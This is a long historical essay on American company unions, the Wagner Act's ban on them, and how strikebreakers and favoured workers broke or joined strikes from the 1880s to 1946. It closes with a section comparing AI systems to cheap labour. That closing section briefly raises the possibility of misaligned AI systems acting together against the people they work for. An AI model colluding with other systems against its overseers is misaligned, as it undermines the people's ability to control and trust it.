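Company unions spread rapidly again after the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 guaranteed workers' right to organize. Many employers concluded that they now had to deal with their workers collectively, and they preferred to do so through organizations they had set up themselves. In a group of 233 large firms, the share with a company union rose from 38.6 percent in 1929 to 54.0 percent in 1934. The share with a personnel department fell slightly, from 51.9 to 51.0 percent, so these firms had added company unions without adding the staff that earlier employers had thought necessary to run them. In steel, where U.S. Steel had previously refused to have company unions, they covered more than 90 percent of workers by the end of 1934, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steel Workers' Organizing Committee (SWOC)*.

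The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed company unions in 1935. Nelson thinks poorly of its study of more than 300 recent plans but accepts its main finding that most were anti-union in both aim and operation.

### Senator Wagner's objection

Robert Wagner, the New York senator who wrote the law that banned company unions, granted that they had improved personal relations, welfare and discipline, which a single plant could handle on its own. But he said they had "failed dismally to standardize or improve wage levels", because wages depended on whole industries. Pueblo supports his argument, because a mill that paid much more than U.S. Steel would have lost orders. Even a generous manager facing determined representatives therefore had little to offer. Wagner wanted unions that could stop employers from undercutting each other.

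He also thought that an employer could not represent both sides in a negotiation. The labor mediator William Leiserson told Congress that a wage agreement is a contract of sale, and that it loses its purpose if the employer, as the buyer, also insists on acting for the workers through his personnel manager. A representative who depends on the employer for his job, his paid hours and his meeting room may argue well over a broken washroom, but he is much less likely to threaten to close the plant.

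The timing of the plans also casts doubt on whether employers wanted to hear from their workers, since hundreds of companies introduced them within months of the 1933 act. Some, including Weirton Steel, then cited their plans as proof that they were obeying the law while refusing to let the government hold elections or to accept the results. In *United States v. Weirton Steel Co* (1935), the government alleged in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware that the company had imposed its plan to get around its employees' right to choose their own representatives. The court ruled for the company, which strengthened the case for a new law.

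### The case for the better plans

Nelson, who does not defend the plans of 1933, divides company unions into those created under outside pressure, those that businessmen adopted around 1919 because they were in fashion, and those that grew out of a serious effort to manage people better. At least four-fifths of the plans that governments or unions had pressed on employers lasted three years or less. The third group was much smaller, with several hundred firms and perhaps half a million workers at its peak, and Nelson argues that historians have judged it by the faults of the other two.

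His main example is the Industrial Assembly at the Goodyear tire company in Akron, Ohio, founded in 1919. Workers elected a House and a Senate, which passed bills on factory matters. The factory manager could veto a bill, and the Assembly could then appeal to the company's directors. In the year to 1925 the Assembly handled 448 cases, and its members were spending three times as many hours on the work as members had in 1919. The head of the factory, Paul Litchfield, was alarmed at the cost and cut their paid time by almost half. The House responded by refusing to meet for two weeks, the only recorded "strike" by a company union in the 1920s.

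The Assembly had some independence from management, and men who later became officers of the rubber workers' union told interviewers that most employees had been satisfied with it. But Litchfield repeatedly turned down its requests for a general wage increase, and the Assembly could do nothing about it.

At Leeds & Northrup, a Philadelphia instrument maker owned by the Quaker Morris Leeds, managers humiliated the elected council in 1920 by laying off workers and cutting wages without consulting it. Leeds tried to repair the damage by creating an unemployment insurance fund and letting the council run it. The fund gave laid-off workers more than most trade unions of the time could have offered, supporting them for nearly three years of the Depression before it ran out in 1932.

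Kaufman (2000), in *The Case for the Company Union*, goes further than Nelson and concludes that company unions before 1935 did workers more good than harm. His best argument is that the immigrants, women and unskilled men who filled the mass-production plants usually had a choice between a company union and no union. Most unions in the American Federation of Labor organized skilled craftsmen and took little interest in these workers.

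Kaufman relies heavily on Leiserson, who was much friendlier to the plans in the 1920s than in his later testimony to Congress. Leiserson sympathized with trade unions, but he wrote that unskilled and semiskilled workers had recently got more out of company plans than out of organized labor. He also reported that under most plans, especially new ones, employees won about two-thirds of the grievances they brought. This does not show that the plans settled most grievances in workers' favor, because workers may bring only the complaints they expect to win. In the Colorado mines, men kept many grievances to themselves.

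Leiserson's letters are also mixed. In 1928 he told a colleague that employers had used employee representation to keep their plants nonunion more effectively, by conceding some self-government and sometimes higher pay. If he was right, Wagner and Kaufman were describing the same bargain, in which workers got real improvements and had less reason to join a union.

They disagree about whether the improvements would have lasted without the threat of a union. Kaufman points out that the leading companies kept their plans after that threat faded in 1921, and held wages up until the fall of 1931 despite collapsing sales. He thinks they did so because they believed loyal workers were more productive. But he also accepts the economist Sumner Slichter's argument that managers run such plans well only if they have to compete with other firms for workers and with independent unions for workers' loyalty.

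When federal labor boards held secret ballots between 1933 and 1935, about a third of employees voted for their company's plan. Kaufman thinks this understates the plans' popularity, because the boards usually stepped in where there was already a dispute over union recognition. Even without adjusting for that, a third is too large a share of workers to dismiss as dupes.

### How steelworkers took over the company's plans

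U.S. Steel employed about 222,000 people and had kept unions out of its mills since 1901. In 1933 it set up a representation plan at each plant. Within four years, many of the representatives workers had elected under those plans were organizing for a union.

Company union representatives began to organize on their own. In January 1936 most of the representatives at the company's plant in Gary, Indiana, obtained a charter as a local branch of the steelworkers' old and nearly defunct union. Each company union plan covered only one plant, so in March representatives from several plants around Pittsburgh and Youngstown formed a joint council against management's wishes. Arthur Young, a vice-president of U.S. Steel, said that the company would not try to stop them because it would do no good "to buck prevailing sentiment".

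In June 1936 John L. Lewis, the head of the United Mine Workers, launched the Steel Workers' Organizing Committee with a promise of up to $500,000. According to Galenson's *The Unionization of the American Steel Industry*, the committee's chairman, Philip Murray, decided to capture the company unions before trying to replace them. Murray thought most of their representatives were honest men trying to do a good job, and that denouncing them all as stooges would be "both untruthful and poor strategy".

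His organizers first won over influential representatives, who then used the plans' own procedures. They pressed individual grievances as hard as they could. The union's supporters took credit for any they won, and workers thought less of the plan when they lost. They insisted on word-for-word records of meetings, which the committee later quoted in its publicity. They asked for more subcommittees and tried to fill the important places on them. They kept demanding better wages and hours to raise workers' interest in a union.

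In late August the Pittsburgh-Youngstown council, which spoke for 48,000 workers, asked for a raise. Representatives from twelve tin mills demanded a minimum of $5 a day. Benjamin Fairless, who ran U.S. Steel's largest subsidiary, Carnegie-Illinois, replied in a public letter that the company could not afford a general increase. Murray then published a statement that used the company's profit figures to support the company unions' demand. Representatives at the Homestead plant threatened to take the question to arbitration, which their plan allowed.

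The company tried to regain control by expanding the plans' role. In October it agreed to a district council that could bargain for several plants at once, which it had always refused. In November it raised the pay of common laborers from 47 to 52.5 cents an hour and offered the representatives one-year contracts. The new rate came to $4.20 for an eight-hour day, 80 cents less than the $5 demanded.

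By then the organizing committee claimed the support of 1,534 of the industry's roughly 2,500 company union representatives, about 61 percent, and 82,000 members, about 17 percent of the industry's wage earners. By its own figures, it had made much more progress with the elected representatives than with the workers who had elected them.

The committee then changed strategy and accused U.S. Steel before the National Labor Relations Board of illegally dominating the plans. It also gathered 250 representatives from 42 plants to start recruiting openly. Representatives loyal to the company responded by forming a defense committee, removing the union's supporters from the leadership of the Pittsburgh district council, and beginning to make the council independent enough to qualify as a lawful union. In February 1937 they adopted their opponents' demand for $5 a day.

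Myron Taylor, the chairman of U.S. Steel, had been secretly meeting Lewis since January, and on March 2, 1937, Carnegie-Illinois recognized the organizing committee without a strike. The agreement included the $5 minimum and a forty-hour week, but it covered only the union's own members. According to *U.S. Steel Recognizes the Steel Workers Organizing Committee*, the company hoped to keep its employee representation plans going as a counterweight to the union. The Supreme Court made that difficult the following month, when it upheld the ban on company-dominated unions.

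### Why it worked there

Hogler (1999), in *Changing forms of workplace representation*, finds it ironic that plans intended as a substitute for a union became the means of unionizing U.S. Steel. They were certainly one of the means, but the committee's own lawyer, Lee Pressman, later admitted that the committee could not have won an election at the company in early 1937. Galenson thinks that Taylor might well have beaten it in a strike, though with heavy losses. U.S. Steel was making large profits after losing money every year from 1931 to 1934, and there were rumors that Britain would not order steel for its rearmament without a guarantee against stoppages. The capture of the plans left Taylor without a credible alternative to Lewis, but he might still have chosen to fight if the company had not been making profits.

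At Pueblo in 1919, too, representatives became union organizers, and they brought nearly the whole workforce out on strike, which the committee at U.S. Steel could not have done. They lost because the national strike failed. No federal law protected them, and their employer could close the works and wait. In 1937 the representatives could complain to a labor board and had the support of a well-financed national organization.

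It probably also helped that U.S. Steel's plans were new. The company had adopted them hurriedly in 1933, so its workers had not had long to benefit from them. Bethlehem Steel had run its plan since 1918. When the law forced a change there, serving representatives set up a successor organization. The National Labor Relations Board's *Bethlehem Steel Corp* (1941) held that they had done this on the company's behalf. At Standard Oil of New Jersey and the chemical company DuPont, which had well-established plans and good conditions, many workers moved into independent local unions confined to one company. Only 3 percent of Standard Oil's employees had opted for a trade union by 1947.

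Goodyear fits this pattern less well. Its Assembly was old and fairly effective, but in 1935 Litchfield ignored it when he moved to end the six-hour day, which the company had introduced to share out work during the Depression. The workers struck early in 1936, and after five weeks the Assembly was finished. In 1937 they voted for the rubber workers' union by 8,464 to 3,193. A good record seems to have protected a company union only while the employer kept listening to it.

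Apart from the law and the company's finances, organizers at U.S. Steel had an advantage that the company itself had created. It had held elections that identified the men each department trusted, and had given those men a reason to meet, which helped workers learn each other's intentions. Once these men could also meet across plants, an organizer who won over a few dozen of them could reach tens of thousands of workers.

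### The ban and its later use

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, usually called the Wagner Act, made it illegal for an employer "to dominate or interfere with the formation or administration of any labor organization" or to give one financial or other support. Its definition of a labor organization included any committee or plan in which employees took part and which existed even partly to deal with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or working conditions. An employer could therefore break the law without threatening anyone, by founding a committee, paying for it and discussing wages with it.

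In 1939 the Supreme Court upheld an order to dissolve a shipyard's plan even though employees had voted to keep it. Kaufman finds this hard to reconcile with Wagner's belief in free choice, and asks why the ballot could not have let workers choose between a company plan, a union and no representation. He attributes the ban largely to the New Deal theory that stronger unions would raise wages and so end the Depression, which few economists now accept. That removes one of Wagner's reasons for the ban, but the objection to an employer acting for both sides has nothing to do with the Depression.

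The best-known modern case involved Electromation, a small maker of electrical parts in Elkhart, Indiana. In 1989, after employees protested a cut in their attendance bonus, the company set up five "action committees" of workers and managers to discuss matters such as absenteeism, pay scales and bonuses. Managers chose the topics and decided how many employees sat on each committee. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the committees were employer-dominated labor organizations, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1994. Nobody had proved that the company set up the committees to keep out a union, and the board did not require such proof.

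The ruling alarmed firms that used employee teams to improve quality and efficiency. In 1996 Congress passed a bill to loosen the ban, but President Clinton vetoed it. In 2001 the board held that committees at a Texas can factory were not labor organizations because managers had given them real authority over matters such as production and safety. An employer could therefore lawfully let a committee of workers decide such matters, but ran a legal risk if the committee only made proposals and management responded to them.

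Kaufman (2016), in *Experience with Company Unions and their Treatment under the Wagner Act*, still considered the ban too restrictive and wanted Congress to forbid the abuses but let nonunion companies run committees. Workers have shown some sympathy for this view. In 1994 Richard Freeman and Joel Rogers surveyed about 2,400 employees of private American firms and asked them to imagine an organization that would represent them. Roughly 85 percent preferred one run jointly by employees and management to one run by employees alone. By 63 to 22 percent, respondents preferred an organization that had no power but had management's cooperation to a stronger one that management opposed.

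Respondents may have given the second answer because they were realistic about what happens when management is hostile, and neither answer shows support for the Rockefeller plan. A majority also wanted an outside arbitrator to settle disagreements, whereas the company at Pueblo could always refuse one. The survey is more than thirty years old.

Lifting the ban on company unions might not hurt unions much. American union membership rose from 11.5 percent of workers in 1934 to 27.6 percent in 1939, but *Spurts in Union Growth* (Freeman 1998) shows that it also rose steeply in Norway, Sweden and France during the Depression, so the growth probably did not depend on any one clause of an American law. Canada modeled its own labor law on the Wagner Act in 1944 but left employers free to create representation plans, as long as they did not use them to block a union. Dozens of these plans existed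 when Kaufman wrote in 2000, including one at Imperial Oil that dated from 1922 and descended from Rockefeller's. Canadian union membership was 34 percent, against 16 percent in the United States.

Canada also protected union organizing better than the United States did, so its experience does not show what would happen if Congress lifted the ban and changed nothing else. But it does suggest that the capture of U.S. Steel's plans was not an isolated case. A leader of one Canadian union reported that a third of its new members came from raids on nonunion committees that employers had set up.

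## When outsiders and favored workers broke strikes, and when they joined

Company unions, color bars and graded jobs help an employer in a strike only if they keep people at work. Those who stay on or come in to work may be outsiders whom the strikers' union has shut out, or favored employees with a good job to lose. Both groups have broken some strikes and joined others.

### How often employers replaced strikers

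In the 1880s and 1890s the U.S. Commissioner of Labor collected details of thousands of strikes, including whether the employer hired replacements. Isaac, McKane and Jacobs (2022), in *Pitting the Working Class against Itself*, found that employers did so in about 40 percent of strikes between 1881 and 1886. Strikers won all or part of their demands in 53 percent of all strikes in those years. Whether the employer hired replacements predicted the result better than any other factor in the study, including how solidly the workforce had walked out.

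Rosenbloom (1998), in *Strikebreaking and the Labor Market in the United States, 1881-1894*, reached a similar conclusion from a sample of more than 2,000 strikes. Strikers were much less likely to win when employers hired replacements, even after he allowed for other differences between strikes. He found no link between the use of replacements and the business cycle, even though more people needed work in depressions. Their use varied little with region or city size, and more with the industry, the size of the strike and whether a union had authorized it.

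Employers did not need a new worker for every striker. Isaac and colleagues put the number of replacements in the late nineteenth century at more than half a million, or 10.8 for every 100 strikers. If employers used replacements in 40 percent of strikes throughout the period, and those strikes were of average size, they hired about 27 for every 100 strikers in those strikes. Regular employees who stayed on the job probably did some of the remaining work, but this count leaves them out.

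More than 40 percent of the replacements came from outside the community. They cost more because the employer had to find, transport and sometimes house them. They also did not always cooperate. In 1881 a foundry in Newark brought in 50 men from New York City, who refused to work when they learned there was a strike and demanded a day's pay for the trip.

Replacements may not have caused all the defeats that followed their arrival. Employers might have sent for them after seeing that a strike was already failing. Or, because replacements were expensive, employers might have used them only against the most determined unions, in which case a simple comparison of strikes with and without replacements would understate the damage replacements did.

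Whether replacements broke a strike also depended on the police. In New York, officers clubbed strikers and escorted replacements through the picket lines. In Chicago, Mayor Carter Harrison appointed commanders who sympathized with labor. During several strikes there in 1882, the police let strikers and their neighbors try to talk the replacements into leaving, and the strikers won.

### Black strikebreakers before the New Deal

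Many white unionists believed that Black workers were especially likely to break strikes. *African-American Strikebreaking from the Civil War to the New Deal* (Whatley, 1993) reports 141 incidents of Black strikebreaking between 1847 and 1929, drawn from published histories. Only 12 were south of Virginia. Of those before 1910, 93 percent were in iron, steel, coal, meat packing, railroads or dock work. Most of these industries also had southern branches, where Black workers had learned the trade.

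About two dozen of the incidents of Black strikebreaking on Whatley's list date from 1881 to 1894. *Strikes and the Law in the U.S., 1881-1894* covers more than 12,000 labor disputes from the same years, so his list accounts for roughly one in 500. Whatley warns that the list is a gross undercount, but even if the true number were ten times higher, Black strikebreakers would have appeared in about 2 percent of disputes. Employers used replacements of some kind in roughly 40 percent of strikes. White unionists noticed Black strikebreakers partly because they appeared in the biggest confrontations, including the Homestead steel strike of 1892 and the Pullman railroad strike of 1894.

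European immigrants were a much larger source of replacements. Whatley estimated that between 1890 and 1929, the share of strikes that failed rose by about 1.8 percentage points with each additional 100,000 immigrants in a year. (The article gives the unit as 10,000, but that would put the failure rate above 100 percent in the years with the most immigration.) Unemployment made almost no difference, which agrees with Rosenbloom's finding about the business cycle. Black strikebreaking became more common when immigration fell, so employers seem to have substituted one group for the other.

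Northern employers seldom paid Black and white workers openly different rates for the same job, but the price of their labor, in Bonacich's sense, could still differ. Whatley notes that these employers kept Black workers out of the better jobs and promoted them more slowly. In the South, where most Black people lived, real farm wages were 40 to 50 percent lower than in the North, so a Black worker could do much better by taking a striker's job at the striker's rate of pay.

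He also had less reason than a white worker to want the strike to succeed. Suppose a strike by everyone has a 60 percent chance of winning a raise worth 10 and costs each striker 3. A worker who is sure of sharing the raise expects to end up 3 better off than if nobody had struck. A worker who thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that a victorious union will let him share it has an expected gain of 1.8, so after the cost of striking he expects to be 1.2 worse off. He would oppose the strike even if his own decision settled whether it took place, so this isn't Olson's free-rider problem.

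Strikebreaking sometimes forced a union to change its rules. The Sons of Vulcan, an ironworkers' union, excluded Black workers, and in 1875 Black strikebreakers from Richmond, Virginia, helped defeat it at Pittsburgh. Its successor voted in 1881 to admit Black workers and set out to organize the men in Richmond. When the railroad owner Jay Gould brought in Black strikebreakers in 1886, the Knights of Labor recruited them during the strike.

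Employers may also have hired Black replacements because strikers were more likely to attack them. Local police in a mining town often sided with the miners, but violence gave the governor a reason to send troops, who protected the company's property and its new workers. During an 1877 coal strike at Braidwood, Illinois, the operators first brought in white strikebreakers, and no violence followed. When they brought in Black strikebreakers, the strikers drove some 400 of them and their families out of town. Those driven out returned two days later under the protection of the state militia. Whatley found Black strikebreakers in 9 of the 24 most violent labor disputes in American history.

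Some recruits did not know about the strike until they arrived, but Whatley thinks most knew beforehand. In Black neighborhoods, people argued openly about whether to break a strike, while in most white working-class districts the word "scab" was enough to end the discussion. Milwaukee's Black community was small and feared reprisals, and when its organizations heard in 1922 that a railroad might import Black strikebreakers, they jointly opposed the plan. In Pittsburgh, the main Black newspaper supported the miners' union in the strikes of 1925 to 1928, but Black workers broke those strikes. Many had not yet decided to settle there, and they depended little on white neighbors or workmates.

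### The steel strike of 1919

The national steel strike that began on September 22, 1919, involved both outsiders and favored workers. William Z. Foster, its chief organizer, described it in *The Great Steel Strike and its Lessons* (1920). About half a million people worked in the industry, and by Foster's count some 365,000 of them struck for union recognition and an end to the twelve-hour day.

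The best-paid men made and rolled the steel, were paid by the ton, and were mostly American-born. Foster wrote that unskilled immigrants led the walkout, mechanics followed, and the skilled steelmakers came last, but that in going back to work "the order was just the reverse".

The theory of the labor aristocracy would predict this, but Foster did not think the skilled men were loyal to the companies. He said they wanted better conditions as much as ever, but they had lost many strikes, feared the blacklist, and had spent years in minor positions before getting jobs that would be hard to regain. The companies also appealed to their prejudices. A handbill at one Pennsylvania plant told Americans that union organizers had promised their jobs to Italian laborers.

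Steel companies had once brought in immigrants from eastern and southern Europe to defeat the older unions. By 1919 those immigrants were the most determined strikers. The war had nearly stopped immigration in 1914, so most had been in the country for at least five years, and newcomers no longer competed with them.

Black steelworkers' response varied greatly from place to place:

| Place | Black employees | Joined a union | Went on strike |
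|---|---|---|---|
| Homestead | 1,737 | 8 | 1 |
| Duquesne | 344 | Not given | 0 |
| Clairton | 300 | 6 | 6, for two weeks |
| Cleveland and Wheeling | Not given | All | Foster says they "struck very creditably" |

According to reports from Foster's local organizers, the companies also brought in 30,000 to 40,000 Black strikebreakers, about one for every ten strikers. Foster says most came from the South, but Whatley reports that steel companies in Chicago recruited 8,000 of them in the city's Black district and turned away another 500.

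Some strikebreakers had no choice. Eugene Steward, a 19-year-old from South Carolina, swore in a statement that a guard had locked him and about 200 others into a train at Baltimore. They believed they were going to Philadelphia to work for $4 a day, less $1 for board. The train took them to a steel mill in Monessen, Pennsylvania. When Steward discovered the strike and climbed the fence, guards brought him back and threatened to shoot him if he ran again, but he escaped by rope.

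Brown and Boswell (1995), in *Strikebreaking or Solidarity in the Great Steel Strike of 1919*, tried to explain the local differences using qualitative comparative analysis. They recorded whether each condition was present in each city and looked for the combinations that went with each result. Black workers tended to break the strike where they had recently migrated and where local government repressed the union. They were more likely to join it where they were better established and the union could organize openly.

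Local officials in the mill towns around Pittsburgh did all they could to prevent union meetings, but 90 percent of Homestead's unskilled white workers still struck. Repression alone can't explain why only one Black worker joined them. Homestead suggests that a union that cannot hold meetings will find it hardest to win over newcomers who have no friends among its members.

The unions' own record was the other obstacle. Foster admitted that many of them drew "the color line", and that company agents used this to keep Black workers out of even the unions that would admit them. He also wrote that most of the imported strikebreakers took "a keen delight" in taking white men's jobs, but he had just lost the strike and had little way of knowing how the strikebreakers felt. If a union had barred a man from a trade, he could be glad of a job in it without wanting to hurt anyone.

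### Many nationalities on Hawaii's plantations

Hawaii's sugar planters divided their workforce by nationality and wrote about it openly. They recruited Chinese workers from the 1850s, then Portuguese, Japanese, Puerto Ricans, Koreans and Filipinos. They needed the labor anyway, but in *Pau Hana* (1983) the historian Ronald Takaki quotes a manager who advised employing several nationalities because they seldom went on strike together. Most plantations housed the groups in separate camps, and pay differed by nationality.

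In 1909 about 7,000 Japanese workers on Oahu struck over being paid $18 a month while Portuguese and Puerto Rican workers got $22.50 for similar work. The planters evicted the strikers and hired Hawaiians, Portuguese, Chinese and Koreans at $1.50 a day, roughly twice what the strikers had earned. The authorities jailed the leaders, and the strike collapsed after three months.

The strike cost the planters about $2 million, more than five times the $378,000 a year it would have cost to give the 7,000 strikers an extra $4.50 a month. But the planters would probably have had to extend the raise to other islands, which would have brought the cost to about $1.5 million a year if they employed about 28,000 Japanese workers in all. They may also have thought that giving in would encourage more strikes. Within months, they raised Japanese pay anyway and abolished the official pay difference between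 nationalities. They also began to import many more Filipinos.

By 1920 Filipinos made up about 30 percent of the plantation workforce. In January of that year they struck on Oahu, and the Japanese joined them two weeks later. About 8,300 people stopped work, more than three-quarters of the island's plantation workers. The two groups had separate unions, and their alliance was fragile. The Filipino leader, Pablo Manlapit, called off his union's strike in February and then reversed himself within days, amid accusations of bribery. Many Filipinos had stayed on strike anyway. The planters told the public that the strike was a Japanese plot to take control of the islands.

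Most Koreans kept working during the strike. Japan had annexed Korea in 1910, and a Korean organization announced that its members opposed the Japanese in everything. The planters benefited from this conflict without having caused it, as what Simmel called the "rejoicing third".

The planters evicted about 12,000 people during an influenza epidemic, and the strike failed in July. As in 1909, the planters raised wages a few months later. In 1924 Filipinos struck without the Japanese, and 16 strikers and four policemen died in a clash at Hanapepe, on the island of Kauai.

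The next general sugar strike, in 1946, had a different result. More than 20,000 workers struck for 79 days at 33 of the 34 plantations. They all belonged to the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, which also represented the dockworkers who loaded the sugar. The union put Japanese, Filipino, Portuguese and other members on its committees and translated its meetings. Earlier that year the planters had brought in about 6,000 more workers from the Philippines. Union members in the ship's crew signed them up during the voyage, so the workers most likely to break a strike were already union members when they arrived.

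The strikers won higher pay, and the planters agreed to replace free housing and other benefits with cash wages. This reduced the planters' power to evict strikers from their homes, which they had used in both earlier strikes.

The law had changed as well. A territorial act of 1945 gave Hawaii's farmworkers the right to organize, which the Wagner Act had denied them. By then, many workers of Japanese descent were American citizens by birth and could vote. It's hard to say how much of the victory came from these changes and how much from having one union, but the 6,000 recruits are fairly direct evidence that the union's methods mattered. The planters had used the same tactic before, and this time it failed because the union reached the newcomers first.

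### Ford's Black workers and the strike of 1941

At Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit, some Black workers were both outsiders and favored employees. Most northern manufacturers refused to hire Black workers or kept them in menial work. Ford began hiring them in large numbers around 1920, after appeals from Black ministers. In 1939–40 Black workers made up 11.7 percent of the hourly workforce at River Rouge, compared with 2.5 percent at General Motors and 4 percent at Chrysler.

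Foote, Whatley and Wright's *Arbitraging a Discriminatory Labor Market* (2003) used Ford's personnel records to find out what the company gained. It found almost no difference between Black and white wages. But Ford put Black workers disproportionately in the foundry, where the work was hot and dangerous and the pay was no higher. In the sample of records described in the Chicago Fed's *How Ford Motor’s Equal Pay Policies Reduced Overall Labor Market Discrimination* (2021), 39.9 percent of Black workers had foundry jobs, compared with 4.3 percent of white workers.

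Suppose other employers would pay a white man $6 a day and a Black man $4, and either would want an extra $1 to put up with the foundry. Ford pays everyone $6. A white man in the foundry is $1 worse off than he would be elsewhere, so he quits. A Black man is $1 better off, so he stays. Ford saves the extra dollar it would need to keep a white man there, and the payroll shows equal pay.

The records fit this explanation. Workers quit the foundry more often than other departments, but within any department Black workers quit much less often than white ones. A Ford job was valuable to Black men largely because other employers discriminated against them, so Ford could win their loyalty without paying them more than anyone else.

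Many Black workers had few alternatives. Maloney and Whatley (1995) write in *Making the effort* that Ford employed half of Detroit's Black men in 1940 but only 14 percent of the white men. Foote and colleagues reproduce figures of about 11,000 Black workers at Ford's Michigan plants and about 33,600 employed Black men living in Detroit. These figures imply that the share of Black men was at most a third, which is still very large for one company. Black ministers who could recommend men for jobs at Ford had a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Foote and colleagues think Ford's hiring encouraged anti-union feeling among its Black workers and in the wider Black community.

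The United Auto Workers closed Ford's River Rouge plant on April 1, 1941, after the company fired several union men. Between about 1,500 and 2,500 people stayed inside, most of them Black, and some fought the pickets with iron bars and other weapons. At least three-quarters of the plant's nearly 10,000 Black workers were not inside. Those who stayed were too few to run a plant with more than 80,000 jobs. The employer in the earlier example needed 40 workers out of 100, while Ford had about 3 out of 100.

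Some workers may have stayed for several reasons. They could lose the best job open to them by joining the strike. Ford had been hiring Black workers for twenty years, while the UAW was asking them to trust that its white members would treat them fairly after a victory. The union's constitution admitted everyone, but at other companies many white members wanted to keep Black workers out of the better jobs. Once the fighting had started, anyone who changed his mind also had to walk out through a hostile crowd.

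The UAW had hired Black organizers before the strike, and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) now took its side. The NAACP's head, Walter White, came to Detroit and urged the men to leave the plant, and some did. This was a great change from 1924, when, Whatley reports, the NAACP warned the American Federation of Labor that the Black worker would soon be "in a position to break any strike". In 1935 it asked Congress to deny the Wagner Act's protection to unions that discriminated, but Congress did not. Since the law now protected unions even if they discriminated, Black workers had more to gain from belonging to them.

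Michigan's governor mediated instead of sending troops to reopen the plant, and the strike ended after ten days. In May the UAW won a government-run election with about 70 percent of the vote. Ford then agreed to a contract that required all its production workers to join the union and banned racial discrimination. Shelton Tappes, a Black foundry worker, helped negotiate it. The foundry, where Ford had concentrated its Black workers, became a union stronghold.

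Some white members still opposed Black workers' advancement after the contract. In 1943 about 25,000 white workers walked out at the Packard plant in Detroit when the company promoted three Black men. The UAW's leaders opposed the walkout and helped end it.

### What changed between the defeats and the victories

| Strike | Who worked | Strikers' organization | Government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
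| Steel, 1919 | Returning skilled men; Black and other replacements | Many craft unions, some closed to Black workers | Many local bans on meetings | Lost |
| Oahu, 1909 | Other nationalities, at double pay | Japanese only | Jailed the leaders | Lost, then a raise |
| Oahu, 1920 | Koreans, Portuguese, Hawaiians and others | Separate Japanese and Filipino unions | No legal right to organize | Lost, then a raise |
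| Ford, 1941 | A small minority, mostly Black | One union, open to all | Federal right to organize | Won |
| Hawaii, 1946 | Very few | One union, open to all | Territorial right to organize | Won |

Strikers won when they had one union for everyone and lost when they had several unions or left a large group out. But both victories also came after the law had begun to protect unions, so the table doesn't show whether union structure or legal protection explains them. Brown and Brueggemann (1997) faced the same difficulty in *Mobilizing Interracial Solidarity* when they compared the 1919 steel strike with the successful drive of 1937. They concluded that Black and white steelworkers united only after unions for the whole industry had replaced craft unions, the split in the labor market had eased, and organizers had adopted practical methods of recruiting Black workers. They added that the effect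 of each change depended partly on government action and the state of the economy.

Comparisons are more useful when the law was the same on both sides. In 1919 Black steelworkers struck in Cleveland but not in Homestead, and no federal law protected either group. The Knights of Labor recruited Gould's strikebreakers half a century before the Wagner Act. An open union could therefore sometimes win over outsiders without legal protection, though local officials could make this much harder.

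Outsiders were more likely to believe a union's promise if they could see people like themselves in positions of authority, because formal openness was not enough. The publisher's summary of Boswell, Brown, Brueggemann and Peters's *Racial Competition and Class Solidarity* uses the term "miners' formula" for a union backing its talk of racial equality by appointing Black organizers and officials. The longshoremen's union did much the same with its mixed committees in Hawaii. An official from the excluded group can complain, resign or lead his members out if the union breaks its word, so appointing him is riskier for the union than making a speech, and harder to take back.

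Working side by side did not always build solidarity. Black and white men worked in the same departments at River Rouge, but Ford forbade workers to talk to each other unless the job required it. Foote and colleagues think this strict discipline helped the company integrate the plant with little friction. It also kept workers from finding out whether they could rely on one another. Hawaii's plantation workers still lived in separate camps in the 1940s, but union meetings brought them together to discuss a strike.

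The cost of replacements mattered most when strikers were already divided. In 1909 the planters could afford to pay replacements double because workers of other nationalities were already on the island and most were willing to replace the strikers. In 1946 hardly anyone was willing, so it mattered little how much the planters could have offered.

### Strikes that historians remember

Historians were more likely to study large, violent or racially charged strikes, because these produced investigations, court cases and memoirs. A quiet strike at a small factory might leave only one line in a government table. Whatley took his incidents from published histories, so his list reflects what historians had already found interesting. He also counts the West Virginia coal strike of 1925 as one incident, although at least 11 companies used Black strikebreakers in it.

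The famous cases make it seem more common than it was for employers to defeat strikes by bringing in outsiders of another race or nationality. In the Commissioner of Labor's records for 1881 to 1886, about 60 percent of strikes involved no replacements. The famous cases also don't show how often outsiders refused to break strikes. The Milwaukee resolution of 1922 is known because a historian studied that city's Black community, and similar decisions elsewhere may have left no trace.

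Even the Commissioner's records leave out strikes that never began. If workers expected their employer to replace them easily, many would not have walked out. The threat of strikebreaking could therefore have been strongest in plants that don't appear in any list of strikes.

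## Whether AI systems could be divided as workers were

Companies now use AI systems for a lot of work that they would otherwise pay people to do. Like the cheaper workers in the earlier history, these systems might undercut or replace better-paid workers. People might also want to keep AI systems divided, if misaligned systems could act together against the people they work for. AI can undercut human workers without wanting anything, but people can win a system over only if they can offer something that changes its behavior.

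### AI as the cheaper labor

In Bonacich's terms, the price of an AI system's labor includes the fee for using it and the costs of setting it up and checking its work. The fee can be low. Based on figures in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, the best models cost about $12 per million tokens, which are fragments of words. A system that produced 100 tokens a second around the clock would cost about $100 a day. It needs no housing or pension, and its user does not have to budget for strikes.

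In a split labor market, the cheaper workers usually want access to the better jobs, but an AI system has no known interest in its price or in which jobs it does. The company that sells its services has a strong interest in both, but it is more like the middlemen who supplied migrants than the migrants themselves.

A union cannot raise the price of an AI system by recruiting it, as it could with cheaper workers, but it can bargain over what employers must pay for using one. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, did this in its 2025 contract for commercials, which covers "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that are not copies of real actors. According to the Joint Policy Committee (2025), which bargains for the advertising industry, if such a character appears alongside at least one human in a leading on-camera role, the producer must pay 1.5 times the usual session fee, plus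 pension and health contributions. If the session fee is $800, the synthetic performer costs $1,200 before contributions, so the producer saves nothing on fees by using one.

South Africa's high minimum wages had a similar effect on employers, but they deprived Black workers of the chance of a job. As far as anyone knows, a high price for synthetic performers does them no comparable harm. It instead hurts the producers and the companies that sell the technology.

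The union hoped for a similar rule in film and television in 2026. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* describes the expected proposal, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Producers would have paid a human actor's wage into a compensation fund whenever they used a synthetic performer. The studios refused to consider it, saying that their use of such performers was still hypothetical.

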